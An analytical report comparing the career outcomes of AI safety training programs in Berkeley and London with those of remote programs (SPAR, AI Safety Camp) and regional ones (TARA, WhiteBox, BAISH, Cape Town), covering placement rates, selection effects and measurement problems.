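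Many people with the right passport can't come either. Fox and colleagues mention partners, family and culture as reasons talented people in London don't move to the Bay Area, and the same reasons keep people in Lagos or Warsaw from moving to London. MATS pays for travel and housing, so the cost of moving is less of an obstacle than what a person would leave behind. Someone with a good job may have to resign for a twelve-week program that guarantees nothing afterward.

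Visa rules can make family duties harder to manage. MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates work 20 hours a week, but fellows who need a J-1 visa can't do this in Berkeley. A Brazilian parent who wants to work part-time while caring for a young child would have to do so remotely or from the UK.

Even after being admitted, almost half of the fellows in the 2024 extension worked remotely, mainly for visa and personal reasons. Some already lived in the US but preferred not to be in Berkeley. A few mentioned that places such as India lack a local research community, so working remotely there can mean working alone.

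These people had already managed to spend ten weeks in the main program or take part in it remotely. The larger group is probably those who didn't apply because the program was in person in Berkeley, and no program can count them from its application data.

### Why the pattern lasts

A hub tends to keep growing after the reasons for starting it have weakened, because each organization that arrives makes the place more useful to the next. MATS, for example, sent its extension fellows to London, partly for visa reasons, and they rented desks at LISA. Apollo Research, whose founders had got to know each other at MATS, was also a tenant. By 2024 the building housed enough such groups that Pivotal preferred it to Switzerland. Pivotal's fellows then made LISA more useful to the next arrival, and those who found work in London stayed on as colleagues and possible mentors.

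The labs cluster too. AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025, according to TNW's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups* (2026). Companies want to hire from one another and from the same universities, so they put up with the rents.

Several of the original reasons have since disappeared. Lightcone's office has closed, MATS is no longer a Stanford project, and its foreign fellows no longer have to rely on short business visits to enter the US. Yet MATS is still in Berkeley, and London, which once hosted only extensions, now hosts the main program too. It is therefore hard to tell from today's hubs whether the labs caused the clustering. The labs could have mattered little in 2021 and a great deal now, as more of their staff became mentors and more fellows went to work for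 them. The history suggests roughly this for Berkeley, but in London the labs probably mattered from the beginning.

Growth also puts some people off. In 2022, one of Lightcone's leaders wrote that many researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment, and that several reported better ideas after getting away from it. The writer wasn't sure that these researchers' work had improved. So far, more than enough newcomers have arrived to replace anyone who left.

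A program choosing a city today might do just as well in Geneva if MATS, Constellation and twenty nonprofits moved there too, but it can't make them move. Starting a new hub is also expensive. Lightcone spent about $110,000 a month on rent, food and contractors for its Berkeley office, not counting its own staff, and that was in a city where the researchers already lived. A new hub would also need employers who could hire the fellows when the program ended, or most fellows would leave for Berkeley or London.

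## Have remote programs achieved comparable outcomes?

Remote programs report much lower placement rates than the programs in Berkeley and London. Remote participants also have less experience, work fewer hours and get less staff support, so the gap could be large even if distance made no difference. The evidence comes mainly from SPAR, AI Safety Camp and MATS fellows who worked remotely.

### SPAR's results

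SPAR is the largest of the remote programs and is growing quickly. In autumn 2025 it had 309 fellows in 55 countries, according to Kairos. It received 6,000 applications for a 2026 round with well over 500 expected places, up from 2,400 applications six months earlier (Kairos, 2026). That implies an acceptance rate of a little over 8%, compared with about 3% at Pivotal. SPAR doesn't require research experience and says many successful fellows had none.

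In September 2026, Kairos counted around 80 people who had moved into full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs. It had an AI agent search for past participants now working full-time in AI safety, starting from its own records, and staff then checked each person by hand. They counted only people at organizations they considered committed to the same mission, a standard Kairos describes as relatively high.

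Kairos has trained more than 1,000 people, according to its job advertisement *Head of SPAR*, so the 80 are about 8% of them. SPAR's own placement rate can't be calculated from these figures, because Kairos also runs Pathfinder, which supports students who organize AI safety groups at universities, and doesn't say how many of the 80 came from each program. Pathfinder had only 65 fellows in autumn 2025, so most of the 1,000 were probably in SPAR. If SPAR trained 800 of them, its rate could be anything up to 10%.

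Kairos calls its count conservative, and it probably is. An automated search can easily miss people who say little about themselves online. Many participants are still students, and some had finished only months earlier. The count also appears to leave out independent researchers and PhD students, who may be part of the 80% that MATS reports.

On the other hand, some of the 80 may owe their jobs mainly to another program. Someone who went from SPAR to MATS and then joined Redwood would count as a success for both programs. Kairos believes its programs were the main cause in a large fraction of cases. It bases this on surveys before and after its programs, and on the many people who had taken part in nothing else in the field. It gives no figures for either.

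SPAR also requires only 65 to 260 hours over the whole program, compared with 480 for the main part of MATS. A 2025 listing, *Mentor*, described SPAR as a volunteer program, so presumably many fellows had to fit it around a job or a degree.

Mentoring time is a less likely explanation for the gap. SPAR lets mentors commit 2 to 10 hours a week, though they may have to divide this among several fellows, and the median MATS fellow in winter 2023-24 had two hours of contact. Mentors' reputations may matter more. SPAR's mentors include researchers from Google DeepMind, Apollo and UK AISI, but it typically asks only that mentors have the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. A reference from a mentor with only that much experience may not help much with employers who rely on people they already know.

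SPAR also had very few staff until recently. Kairos employed three people in January 2026. It is now hiring research managers for SPAR to support newer mentors, and it no longer wants to minimize spending on things like computing. If more SPAR fellows find jobs after these changes, that would suggest that limited support held the program back more than distance did.

SPAR fellows can meet employers at an online Demo Day, where they present posters and give short talks. SPAR invited METR, MATS, Constellation and Coefficient Giving, among others, to the career fair at its December 2025 event. The fair was open to fellows alone for half an hour and then to the public for an hour. Fellows can ask about a job in that time, but employers have little chance to learn how someone works.

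### What Arb Research found at AI Safety Camp

The evidence on AI Safety Camp is older but more detailed. The camp's organizers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024). Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb wanted to know how many participants had become AI safety researchers who wouldn't have joined the field without the camp.

Arb traced the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. All three took place online, and enough time had passed for participants to publish something. Of the 101, 21 had no publications on AI before the camp and at least one afterward, not counting the camp project and any follow-up work. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

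Arb also sent a survey to participants from every camp, including the early ones, and 24 of 249 replied.

| What Arb measured | Result | Out of whom |
|---|---|---|
| First publication on AI after the camp | 21 (21%) | 101 people from camps 4–6 |
| Plausible change of career toward AI safety | 8 (8%) | The same 101 people |
| Said the camp was pivotal in starting alignment work | 4 (17%) | 24 survey respondents |
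| Said the camp nudged them in a direction they were already going | 8 (33%) | 24 survey respondents |
| Work on AI safety, including side projects | 17 (71%) | 24 survey respondents |
| Mentioned their camp work in later applications | 14 (70%) | 20 survey respondents |

Arb's most reasonable estimate was that the camp had turned 8% of participants into researchers. It put the rate for future camps at 5–10%, with 70% confidence. A sample of 101 leaves more uncertainty than that, since the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The survey is even weaker evidence, because the 17% falls to 1.6% if nobody who ignored the survey thought the camp was pivotal.

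The eight include Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood and whom Arb considered representative of the group. They would not include someone who took a policy job and never published, or an experienced machine learning researcher who switched to safety because of the camp. But a single publication on AI isn't a career in AI safety, and there was no comparison group to show how many similar people start publishing without the camp. Arb acknowledges that the camp attracts people who are already interested in the field. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an evaluation that the organizers didn't commission, also found that participants were already on their way into the field.

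The 8% is not directly comparable to the 80% that MATS reports, because MATS counts everyone who now works in the field, including people who would have done so anyway, while Arb tried to exclude them. By a standard closer to MATS's, 71% of the camp's survey respondents were working on AI safety. That figure is too generous, because it includes side projects and only about a tenth of participants replied.

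The survey also shows that people can make lasting contacts online. The median respondent had been in touch with five other participants since the camp, and several with 10 to 15. Some respondents had attended in person, though, and Arb doesn't separate their answers from the rest.

### Objections to the assessment

AI Safety Camp's organizers had close ties to Arb, which they hired to evaluate the camp. Two of Arb's founders are alumni, and the camp lists Arb among the organizations that came out of conversations there. Arb's example of a typical researcher from the survey was Gavin Leech, one of its own founders. Leech stayed out of the evaluation and gave it to Holton, who had no connection to the camp, but Yagudin had attended early editions.

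These details about the evaluators come from the comments on a fundraising appeal that AI Safety Camp published around the same time. One commenter argued that evaluators rarely criticize a client strongly, even on a one-off contract, because they feel indebted. The organizers replied that they had asked for honest research, partly to test their own beliefs, and didn't expect to hire Arb again. One of them still advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt." If the ties did influence Arb, it still preferred the lower figure of 8% to 21%.

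Another critic thought the number of new researchers, which Arb had counted, was a poor measure of a program's impact because a few researchers produce most of the valuable work. This critic also found only two papers from camp projects since 2022, neither at a top conference. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, agreed that exceptional researchers matter and said the camp had produced some. She was less certain how many of them would have succeeded without it, and had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni for a second report.

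Linsefors said that most of the camp's value comes from the skills people gain rather than the papers. The camp deliberately sets a lower bar than MATS for both project leaders and participants, and some of the people it accepts later get into MATS. Project leaders propose a project and must work on it, which is easier than mentoring in general. This lets the camp grow without competing for well-known mentors, but it also means that fewer participants finish with a reference from one.

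Several alumni defended the camp. One, a researcher at Apollo, said there was a good chance they would never have entered the field without it, and thought that four of the six people on their interpretability team had attended. Another, who had done both the camp and MATS, found MATS more valuable but wasn't surprised, since it is full-time and in person. A comparison from someone who did both is useful, but they couldn't separate the effect of the extra hours from the effect of being there in person.

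A more serious problem is that the camps Arb studied may have been better than later ones. An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, was happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps but recommended against paying for the one planned for 2023. The evaluator was unenthusiastic about almost all of that camp's research directions and project leaders. Distance can't explain this decline, if it was real, because the camps in Arb's sample were online too.

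However, Remmelt Ellen, one of the organizers, considers the fourth camp one of the two worst, because the pandemic forced them to move it online in a hurry. Arb's figures could therefore be too high or too low for an online camp today.

### What the camp's alumni have done

While raising money for its eleventh edition in 2025, AI Safety Camp reported that its alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organizations. The 249 participants Arb counted and the 130 in the ninth edition total about 380 people, or roughly nine participants for every known job. Including the tenth edition would lower the share of jobs per participant. The 43 jobs are only those the organizers know about, and some people may have held more than one.

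Few of the jobs are at frontier labs. The organizers list one job at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, plus two internships and a contract. They wouldn't want many more, because they consider positions at OpenAI harmful on balance and are "seriously concerned" about those at other labs. Some of the camp's projects aim to slow down or stop AI development, and such projects do little to prepare participants for a job at Anthropic. The low number of lab hires is therefore weak evidence about whether remote training works.

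Projects that began at the camp have also received $1.4 million in later grants, up from the roughly $600,000 in Arb's assessment. About 65% of the total went to two projects, including $305,000 to one that Ellen leads, so the total is a poor guide to how well a typical participant's project does.

AI Safety Camp counts two founders and four employees of Apollo among its alumni, while Apollo's head credits MATS with making the company possible. Both programs may deserve credit, since someone can discover the field through an online camp and then find a cofounder in Berkeley. But adding up the two programs' successes would count Apollo twice.

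For some alumni, neither Berkeley nor London was the right place to go next. Marcel Mir joined the ninth camp after a master's degree in law and worked on how AI developers could disclose copyrighted training data under the EU's AI Act. Mir later called the camp "my gate into AI governance" while preparing to move to Brussels to work at the Center for Democracy and Technology. A program near the frontier labs would have been an odd choice for this kind of work.

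Working online also lets a project take on many people at once. AI Safety Camp's summary of its tenth edition lists 23 members for one interpretability team. On a team that large, each member can get only a small share of the leader's attention. In its appeal for the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp gave no new count of jobs, but said it would examine the research assumptions behind proposed projects more rigorously, which would partly address the concerns of the Long-Term Future Fund's evaluator.

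### Remote fellows within MATS

MATS's 2024 extension phase offers a fairer comparison because its remote and in-person fellows had passed the same selection process and completed the same main program. Of the 36 fellows, about 16 worked remotely, roughly as many signed up to work from LISA, and four worked from Berkeley.

MATS doesn't report results by location. Around 75% of the fellows published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. If that figure covers all 36 fellows, about 27 of them published. Only 20 fellows had an office, so at least about seven of the 16 remote fellows must have published, and possibly all 16 did.

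The surveys don't narrow this down. Most of the 16 people who answered the survey at the end of the extension had been based at LISA, and MATS doesn't say where the 18 who answered the later survey had worked. Even complete data might not have settled the question. If 12 of the 16 fellows in London had found jobs and only 8 of the 16 remote fellows had, the difference could easily be due to chance.

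The groups' working arrangements also overlapped. Of the London fellows, 58% used LISA regularly, but 17% came rarely or never, despite having signed up. Some remote fellows had access to shared offices such as Constellation.

Remote fellows still had their mentors, and MATS offered every fellow a research manager. The main things remote fellows lacked were company and a place to work. MATS didn't usually pay for office space outside its hubs, and remote fellows couldn't easily join the weekly talks at LISA or chat with other researchers afterward. Some fellows in the extension felt more isolated than they had in the main program. They suggested regular group discussions, especially for those working remotely, and wanted help meeting other people. MATS said it would consider better ways to include remote fellows. Past fellows advised anyone planning to work remotely to choose the location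 carefully and at least visit London or Berkeley.

A program can partly fix these problems without moving everyone to a hub, for example by paying for a desk in a local shared office. It would have more trouble finding lunch company for a fellow in a city without other AI safety researchers.

OpenAI's fellowship may eventually provide a better test. OpenAI mentors both its Berkeley fellows and its remote fellows, and expects each of them to produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The program runs until February 5, 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. Comparing the two groups will require OpenAI to report their results separately, since overall figures like Anthropic's hiring rates don't distinguish remote fellows from in-person ones.

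### Why Kairos also brings people together

Kairos has extensive experience with remote training, and it has been adding in-person programs. In early 2026, it took over a series of short workshops for people considering careers in AI safety or biosecurity. It now considers such workshops among the most effective ways to develop talent for the field, and the best way it knows to get people who have already come across AI safety to start working on it full-time. It expected to hold six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each.

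Kairos gave no figures to support this judgment, which it published while recruiting staff to expand the workshops. But it also runs SPAR, a remote program, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits of meeting in person. Its view fits the Harvard experiment, in which spending one evening in the same room made scientists more likely to work together.

But a workshop that lasts a few days is not a good reason to move to Berkeley for three months. A SPAR fellow in Nairobi could attend one and go home afterward, and organizers can hold one wherever they can find a venue and invite good speakers. Workshops also serve a different purpose, since a few days may be enough to persuade someone to leave a job but not to teach them to do research.

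Kairos runs its longer in-person program, the Generator Residency, in Berkeley with Constellation. The residency is for "generalists," who do work such as managing programs, recruiting and organizing events. It ran from June 15 to August 28, 2026, and the first cohort had 27 residents, according to Kairos's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Residents were to spend the first few weeks meeting people in Constellation's network and working out a project.

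Eliana Du's summer shows what the location can add. Nicole Ross, who leads the Constellation team that hosts events and visitors, gave the residents a short talk. Du liked Ross's advice and later became her chief of staff. A video talk could have led to the same job, but much of a chief of staff's work is easier in the same building as the person they work for.

Generalists' work depends heavily on knowing people, so being in Berkeley makes more sense for these residents than for someone running experiments on an open model. But Kairos doesn't seem convinced that even generalists have to be there. It is also adding projects for them to SPAR, and it let selected residents apply to continue for three more months, either full-time in person or part-time and remotely.

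It is too early to say whether the residency does better than SPAR. Kairos and Constellation hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time role at an impactful organization within 12 months of the end of the program, by late August 2027. A high rate wouldn't prove much about whether being in Berkeley helps, because the residency is also full-time, has far fewer people and pays for their housing.

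Kairos's own staff mostly work remotely and meet in person three times a year, though the team is centered in the Bay Area. It advertises senior salaries of up to $270,000 there, compared with a standard maximum of $195,000. So Kairos thinks people can do this work remotely, but it is willing to pay some of them more to live near the hub.

### Could a database replace personal contacts?

A remote fellow may do excellent work without the right employer hearing about it. Kairos and Constellation say that the field matches people to jobs through "ad hoc referrals and personal networks" and regularly misses promising candidates as a result. Programs share information about their applicants, but often in spreadsheets with a dozen different formats.

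Kairos is building a shared database, Talent Commons, to fix this. Programs and employers contribute information about participants and applicants who consent, and anyone recruiting for a participating organization can search all of it. Candidates can see their profiles, add to them or opt out. Kairos is testing the database with MATS, Constellation and its own programs, and plans to add many more organizations.

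For a SPAR fellow far from a hub, the database could replace some of the introductions that people in Berkeley get over lunch. It would be a weaker substitute for the trust that comes from having worked with someone, unless a profile included a detailed assessment from a respected mentor. Since MATS and Constellation are among the first to take part, the database could also make their fellows even easier to find. Remote fellows would gain most if recruiters currently overlook them only because they haven't heard of them.

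Kairos also hopes to use Talent Commons to track how well programs work. If MATS and SPAR both recorded where their fellows lived, how many hours they worked and which jobs they took, researchers could compare remote and in-person fellows with similar experience.

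## Have regional programs achieved comparable outcomes?

Regional programs have helped some participants into AI safety work, but none has published results that match those reported in Berkeley and London. TARA, the Asia-Pacific course that meets on Saturdays, has the best figures. Of the 15 graduates it tracked from its 2025 round, 9 (60%) had a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year, while MATS, Astra and LASR Labs report 80% or more. TARA's figure includes people whose next step was another training program. The gap is still smaller than one might expect, given that TARA is part-time, takes people at an earlier stage and accepted almost half of its applicants in 2025. Most other regional programs are too small or too new to give a useful rate.

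### How TARA works

TARA is for people who can't leave a job, a degree or a family for a full-time program overseas. Its first round ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March 1 to May 31, 2025. It still relied on people in the hubs, since Ryan Kidd of MATS paid for it and ARENA let it use the materials from its London course.

Participants met every Saturday from 9:30 to 5:00 in an office in their own city. After an hour's lecture, they worked through coding exercises in pairs, with a new partner each week. A teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm, supported both cities online. Participants also studied for an average of 3 hours and 25 minutes during the week. They spent three of the 14 weeks on a project, such as building a test of how well a language model understands its own abilities.

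TARA covered about one day of ARENA's course each week. At that pace, the full five-week curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so TARA left out reinforcement learning, which several participants later asked for. TARA rotated partners weekly to help people meet each other, but some found the differences in skill frustrating.

TARA received 46 applications and admitted 21 people without interviews. To discourage dropouts, it took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and promised 165 back to anyone who attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. Nineteen people finished. On average, they put their chances of getting through the ARENA material alone at 42%. This fits what MATS alumni said about the value of peers, since TARA's participants studied together in person while their teacher was remote. However, people who have just enjoyed a course may underrate what they could have done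 without it.

TARA grew quickly in 2026, aiming for seven cities in its first round that year, from Brisbane to Tokyo, according to *Technical Alignment Research Accelerator*. Each teaching assistant was to support about 26 people in two cities with similar time zones, and could live anywhere. That round ended in June, so one-year results for its graduates won't be available until mid-2027.

### Where did TARA's graduates go?

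Soon after TARA's 2025 course, one of its 19 graduates had accepted a place in a research program and three had part-time AI safety roles, which they got through their projects. At the end of its spring 2026 course, ARENA reported no new jobs that could have come from the course. The comparison is rough, because part-time roles are easier to find and ARENA counted on the last day, but it gives no sign that TARA's graduates were slower to find positions.

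After six months, TARA found that 29% of surveyed graduates had gone on to competitive fellowships, such as SPAR and LASR Labs, and 29% had moved into AI safety roles. The one-year figure, from an advertisement for the next round (TARA, 2026), was 9 out of 15, or 60%. If nobody was in both six-month groups, 58% had already found a fellowship or role by then, and the total hardly rose afterward. But TARA doesn't say how many people answered the six-month survey, so the two figures may cover different graduates.

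TARA also doesn't report how many of the nine had fellowships and how many had jobs. If the split was still even, four or five had jobs, or roughly 30% of those tracked. That figure is more relevant for comparison with the hub programs' placement rates, and it is much lower.

It is even less clear how many went to a hub. LASR Labs meets in London, but SPAR is online, so a graduate could have become a SPAR fellow without leaving Melbourne. The people named on TARA's website went in both directions. Zac Broeren, whose project in the 2025 round was about a chess-playing model, now manages TARA's technical program, a job that exists because TARA does. Nelson Gardner-Challis, who helped to organize the round, joined LASR Labs that summer and is now technical lead at Arcadia Impact. (As an organizer, Gardner-Challis wouldn't be one of the nine.)

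Fifteen people are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for a result of 9 out of 15 is about 36% to 80%. The four graduates whom TARA didn't track may also have done worse than the others. If none of them found anything, the rate for all 19 graduates would be 47%.

TARA's organizers thought they had done too little to help participants after the course. They had offered resources and informal guidance, but wished they had steered people toward more concrete next steps, including MATS, LASR Labs and full-time roles. They also wanted more guest talks and introductions to researchers.

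### Results from other regions

The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship has run both in person and online, which allows a rare comparison of the two formats. Its first in-person round had five fellows, three of whom now work in AI safety. A fourth co-founded an organization working on existential risk but has since moved on to other things. The next round was online, and the organizers considered it "subjectively much less effective," although several of its participants also work in the field. The organizers returned to meeting in person for the round that began in January 2026, with one compulsory day a week.

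This is modest evidence for meeting in person, but not for meeting in Berkeley, since the more successful round was in Sydney. The organizers also warn against treating their alumni's careers as the program's counterfactual impact, and note that AI safety has become much more competitive since then.

Cape Town has hosted a more intensive program, the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship (2025), whose fellows study how AI systems can work together safely. Over 1,000 people applied, and ten took part in the three-month program between January and April 2026. They came from countries including South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil. The organizers wanted to offer a cheaper alternative to the hubs in the UK and US, particularly for people whom visa rules keep out.

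The fellows were in Cape Town, but most of their mentors were elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* names eight mentors, none of them at an African institution. They include Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Toronto. The program also gave fellows local support through dedicated research managers. The foundation's account came out in June, two months after the fellowship ended, and doesn't cover the fellows' later careers.

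WhiteBox, a part-time fellowship in Manila, used a similar arrangement on a smaller budget. It looked for outside mentors who could spend about 45 minutes a week on a video call with one or two fellows. WhiteBox Research (2024) reported that 10 of its first 13 participants, whose average age was 21, had gone on to the research phase. It could only forecast their careers at that point, and gave itself a 75% chance that by the end of the year at least one fellow would get a research fellowship, job or grant they wouldn't have had otherwise. It had raised this estimate from 52% after Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, invited five of the fellows to continue their research there.

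In Argentina, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) runs courses, social events and an in-person research fellowship called AISAR. The fellowship had six scholars in late 2025 and planned for 15 in its next edition. BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety community grow* (2026) says the hub helped at least five members into full-time AI safety roles and 20 into outside fellowships and courses. These figures cover the whole hub, not just AISAR, and the five include BAISH's own directors. The community's WhatsApp group has more than 250 members, though many of them may never have looked for a job in the field.

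ML4Good has had far more participants than any of these, although its eight-day residential bootcamps are too short to be fellowships. Carolina Oliveira, who then worked there, told Gergő Gaspar that each bootcamp drew 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places, and that ML4Good was running 12 that year. Its founder had also tried hackathons, talks and online courses, and concluded that bootcamps persuaded more people to work full-time in the field for the money spent. Kairos reached a similar conclusion about its workshops.

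ML4Good has roughly 240 participants a year, so it could produce better outcome data than any other regional program. But Oliveira said there was little follow-up beyond surveys, updates and occasional meetups. ML4Good (2026) lists places alumni have gone, including UK AISI, the European Commission and MATS, but does not give the number who went to each.

The newest regional program is in Singapore. According to SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*, the first fellowship was due to run from September 21 to December 4, 2026, with housing, a stipend and up to $30,000 of computing per project. Its mentors come from Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China as well as Oxford and the National University of Singapore. Singapore may well be a better location than Berkeley for someone who wants to work with Chinese researchers.

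Condor Camp, which has since wound down, held a camp in South Africa for 24 people in November 2024. It reported that eight of them applied to entry-level programs, including Anthropic's fellowship. All eight passed the initial screening, but only two advanced to later stages. Condor Camp also reported that six participants helped found the first AI safety groups at two South African universities, Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch.

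| Program | Cohort | Mentors or teachers | Later careers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARA, Sydney and Melbourne | 21 admitted, 19 finished (2025) | Online | 9 of 15 had a fellowship or role within a year | TARA |
| Sydney AI Safety Fellowship | 5 in the first in-person round | Not stated | 3 work in AI safety | Sydney AI Safety Fellowship |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town | 10 (2026) | 8 named, none at an African institution | Not given | Cooperative AI Foundation |
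| WhiteBox, Manila | 13 admitted, 10 in the research phase (2024) | 3 from outside WhiteBox | Forecasts only | WhiteBox Research |
| AISAR, Buenos Aires | 6 (2025), then 15 | Not stated | Not given separately | BAISH |
| Condor Camp, South Africa | 24 (2024) | Not stated | 2 reached later stages of applications; 6 helped to found university groups | Condor Camp |
| ML4Good, several regions | About 20 per bootcamp | In person | Some employers named, no rate | ML4Good |
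| Singapore AI Safety Fellowship | Size not given (2026) | Singapore, China, UK and elsewhere | Too early | SASH |

### Feeding the hubs or building local research

A regional program can prepare people for the hubs or try to build lasting AI safety research in its own region. Organizers preparing people for the hubs should count how many graduates get into programs such as MATS, or into jobs anywhere, who wouldn't have done so without the program. Those trying to build local research should count the people still working on AI safety in the region several years later, and the paid posts and experienced supervisors available to them. A graduate from Manila who takes a job at Redwood is a success for the first kind of program but a loss for the second, unless they come back or help from abroad.

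Many organizers want to build a local community and also prepare participants for programs elsewhere. In *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, Kyriacos described the mission behind the course as growing a "large, ambitious, and influential local community." After the first round, TARA's organizers presented it mainly as preparation for programs such as MATS and LASR Labs, and said it wasn't meant to replace intensive residential programs. They thought courses like it could train more than 1,000 people a year. At their present size, MATS and LASR Labs could admit few of these people, so at that scale TARA would need other places to send its graduates.

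WhiteBox's targets fit its stated purpose less well. Its long-term goal is a thriving AI safety community in Southeast Asia, but one of its main targets was to get fellows into programs such as MATS, SPAR or Apart's lab. WhiteBox had a practical reason for this, since a young program can show funders an acceptance letter within months, while a research community takes years to build. But if everyone it placed moved to Berkeley, WhiteBox could meet this target every year without bringing Manila any closer to having a research community.

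The best argument for local research is that many capable people will never move. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* makes this argument about mid-career people, and proposes shared offices in more cities where they could found organizations or work remotely for existing ones. It also suggests that more hubs would reduce groupthink, citing the different priorities of the British and Californian communities. A commenter on WhiteBox's funding proposal raised the value of going to Berkeley. Tan, one of WhiteBox's founders, agreed that a visit was worthwhile for those who could afford it, but said that would be difficult for many potential researchers in Southeast Asia.

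*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* also gives the main argument against new hubs. If researchers gain a lot from being close together, a new hub could do harm by drawing people away from the Bay Area or London. The risk depends on whom the program attracts. TARA recruits people who can't relocate, so it probably takes few fellows away from Berkeley. The Singapore fellowship flies people in, some of whom could presumably have gone to London instead.

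A program can also be held in a region without doing much to build research there. PIBBSS, which supports researchers moving into AI safety from other fields, held its summer 2026 fellowship in London and is now running one in Cape Town for about 20 people. It accepts applicants from all countries and pays for a return flight (PIBBSS, 2026), so many of these fellows will probably leave in February. Their results will still be interesting because the same organization will have run similar programs in a hub and outside one within a year.

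### Are there jobs to stay for?

Local research needs employers, and regional programs differ widely in their access to them. Pivotal gave up on building a hub in Switzerland partly because fellowships alone did little to keep people there. Australia's government has since begun setting up its own AI Safety Institute. Good Ancestors' *Join the Founding Team* lists founding roles there for Australian citizens, most with a deadline of January 18, 2026. That deadline fell within a year of TARA's first round, so some TARA graduates could have applied, though TARA doesn't report whether any did.

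In Cape Town, the university offers posts for PhD students and research assistants. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security's *About the Hub* lists 15 honours students, 4 master's students and 1 PhD student. This gives students a local path into research, but there are far fewer of them beyond honours level, and they will need supervisors and jobs when they finish. The organizers of the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship said African universities had a growing demand for AI safety researchers, and hoped their fellows would help meet it.

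BAISH is further from being able to employ researchers. Its 16 volunteers each have limited time, and its directors have paid some staff out of their own donations. It has asked for money to hire senior people at about $3,000 a month because it concluded that it can't attract them without salaries. An organizer in Colombia takes BAISH as a model. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes the goal as a "self-sustaining local pipeline" into AI safety careers, though most of those careers could be abroad.

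### Do graduates stay?

None of these programs has published the share of its graduates who stayed in the region. The Sydney fellowship reports that three of its first five fellows work in AI safety, but not where they work. TARA's figures don't show where its nine are either.

BAISH lists 25 outside placements for 20 members, so some members must have attended more than one program. Almost half of the placements were at ML4Good (eight) and SPAR (four), neither of which required anyone to leave Argentina for more than a couple of weeks. Two were at ARENA in London, which lasts four or five weeks. A count of people who "went on to" outside programs can therefore look like emigration when most of them soon return or never leave.

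People can also work for employers in the hubs without leaving their home countries. The founder of AI Safety South Africa, which ran the Cape Town fellowship, led a team of four that completed paid evaluation projects for UK AISI. Two people who attended Condor Camp in South Africa also worked on evaluations for UK AISI through AI Safety South Africa. This work gave people in South Africa experience that an employer in London might recognize, although it consisted of projects rather than permanent jobs.

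Others have joined organizations or programs based in the hubs. AI Safety South Africa says it helped at least ten people make major career changes toward AI safety, including a software engineer at BlueDot Impact and a MATS fellow. The engineer may not have moved, and the fellow may not have either, because MATS sometimes allows remote work.

Money may matter as much as the wish to stay. The number of participants in the Condor Camp in South Africa who saw funding as a barrier to working in AI safety rose from 5 before the camp to 10 by the end, while the number worried about lacking knowledge fell from 15 to 8. Participants had come to see the subject as more manageable, but they had also learned how few ways there were to get paid for working on it.

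## Can the outcomes be compared fairly?

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Of the people Kairos has trained, mostly in SPAR, about 8% have full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much of this gap is due to MATS being in Berkeley, because the two organizations also admit different people, ask for different amounts of work, offer different pay and support, and count different things as success.

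### What makes up the gap

The difference between two programs' placement rates is a sum of four parts:

> difference in rates = *L* + *F* + *S* + *D*

Here *L* is the effect of location, *F* is the effect of the program's other features (such as hours, pay and length), *S* is the selection effect, and *D* is the effect of defining a placement differently.

Imagine turning MATS into SPAR one step at a time. Send the MATS fellows home but keep their mentors, stipends and hours, and the drop in their placement rate is *L*. Cut the hours, pay and staff support to SPAR's level, and the further drop is *F*. Replace the fellows with SPAR's, who have less experience and are often still students, and the drop is *S*. Then count only the jobs that Kairos would count, and the last drop is *D*. (The sizes depend somewhat on the order of the steps. Being in Berkeley may do more for someone working 40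 hours a week than for someone working five.)

Only *D* can be estimated, even roughly. Independent researchers made up 29 points of the 78% in MATS's 2024 survey. If MATS's 80% has the same mix, about 50% of alumni have a job or internship, and the difference in counting explains about 30 of the 72 points.

That leaves 42 points. Location might account for 25 of them, other features for 7 and selection for 10. Or location might account for 5, other features for 12 and selection for 25. Both splits fit the published figures equally well, as would a split in which location made no difference.

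| Program | Admitted | Time | Pay | What its outcome figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 5.7% received offers, summer 2026 | 480 hours in 12 weeks | $19,200, plus housing, travel and meals | Work in AI safety or security |
| Astra | Not given | 5 months, full-time | $42,000 | Full-time work in AI safety |
| SPAR | A little over 8%, expected for a 2026 round | 65–260 hours in 3 months | Described as a volunteer program in 2025 | Full-time roles at core organizations (all Kairos programs) |
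| TARA | 46%, 2025 | 14 Saturdays, plus about 3.5 hours a week | None | A fellowship or AI safety role within a year |

TARA's definition of success includes someone who finishes the program and then joins SPAR, but Kairos's definition doesn't include that person until they have a full-time job.

Publication counts also depend on how long fellows have had to publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* covers one cohort in which 26 of 42 fellows (62%) had published in the roughly two years since the program. In a later cohort that had had about six months, 12 of 87 (14%) had published. The later cohort had less time, so the gap isn't evidence that MATS got worse. Comparing an old cohort in Berkeley with a new one online would have the same problem, but it would be much harder to notice.

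### What about the people who didn't answer?

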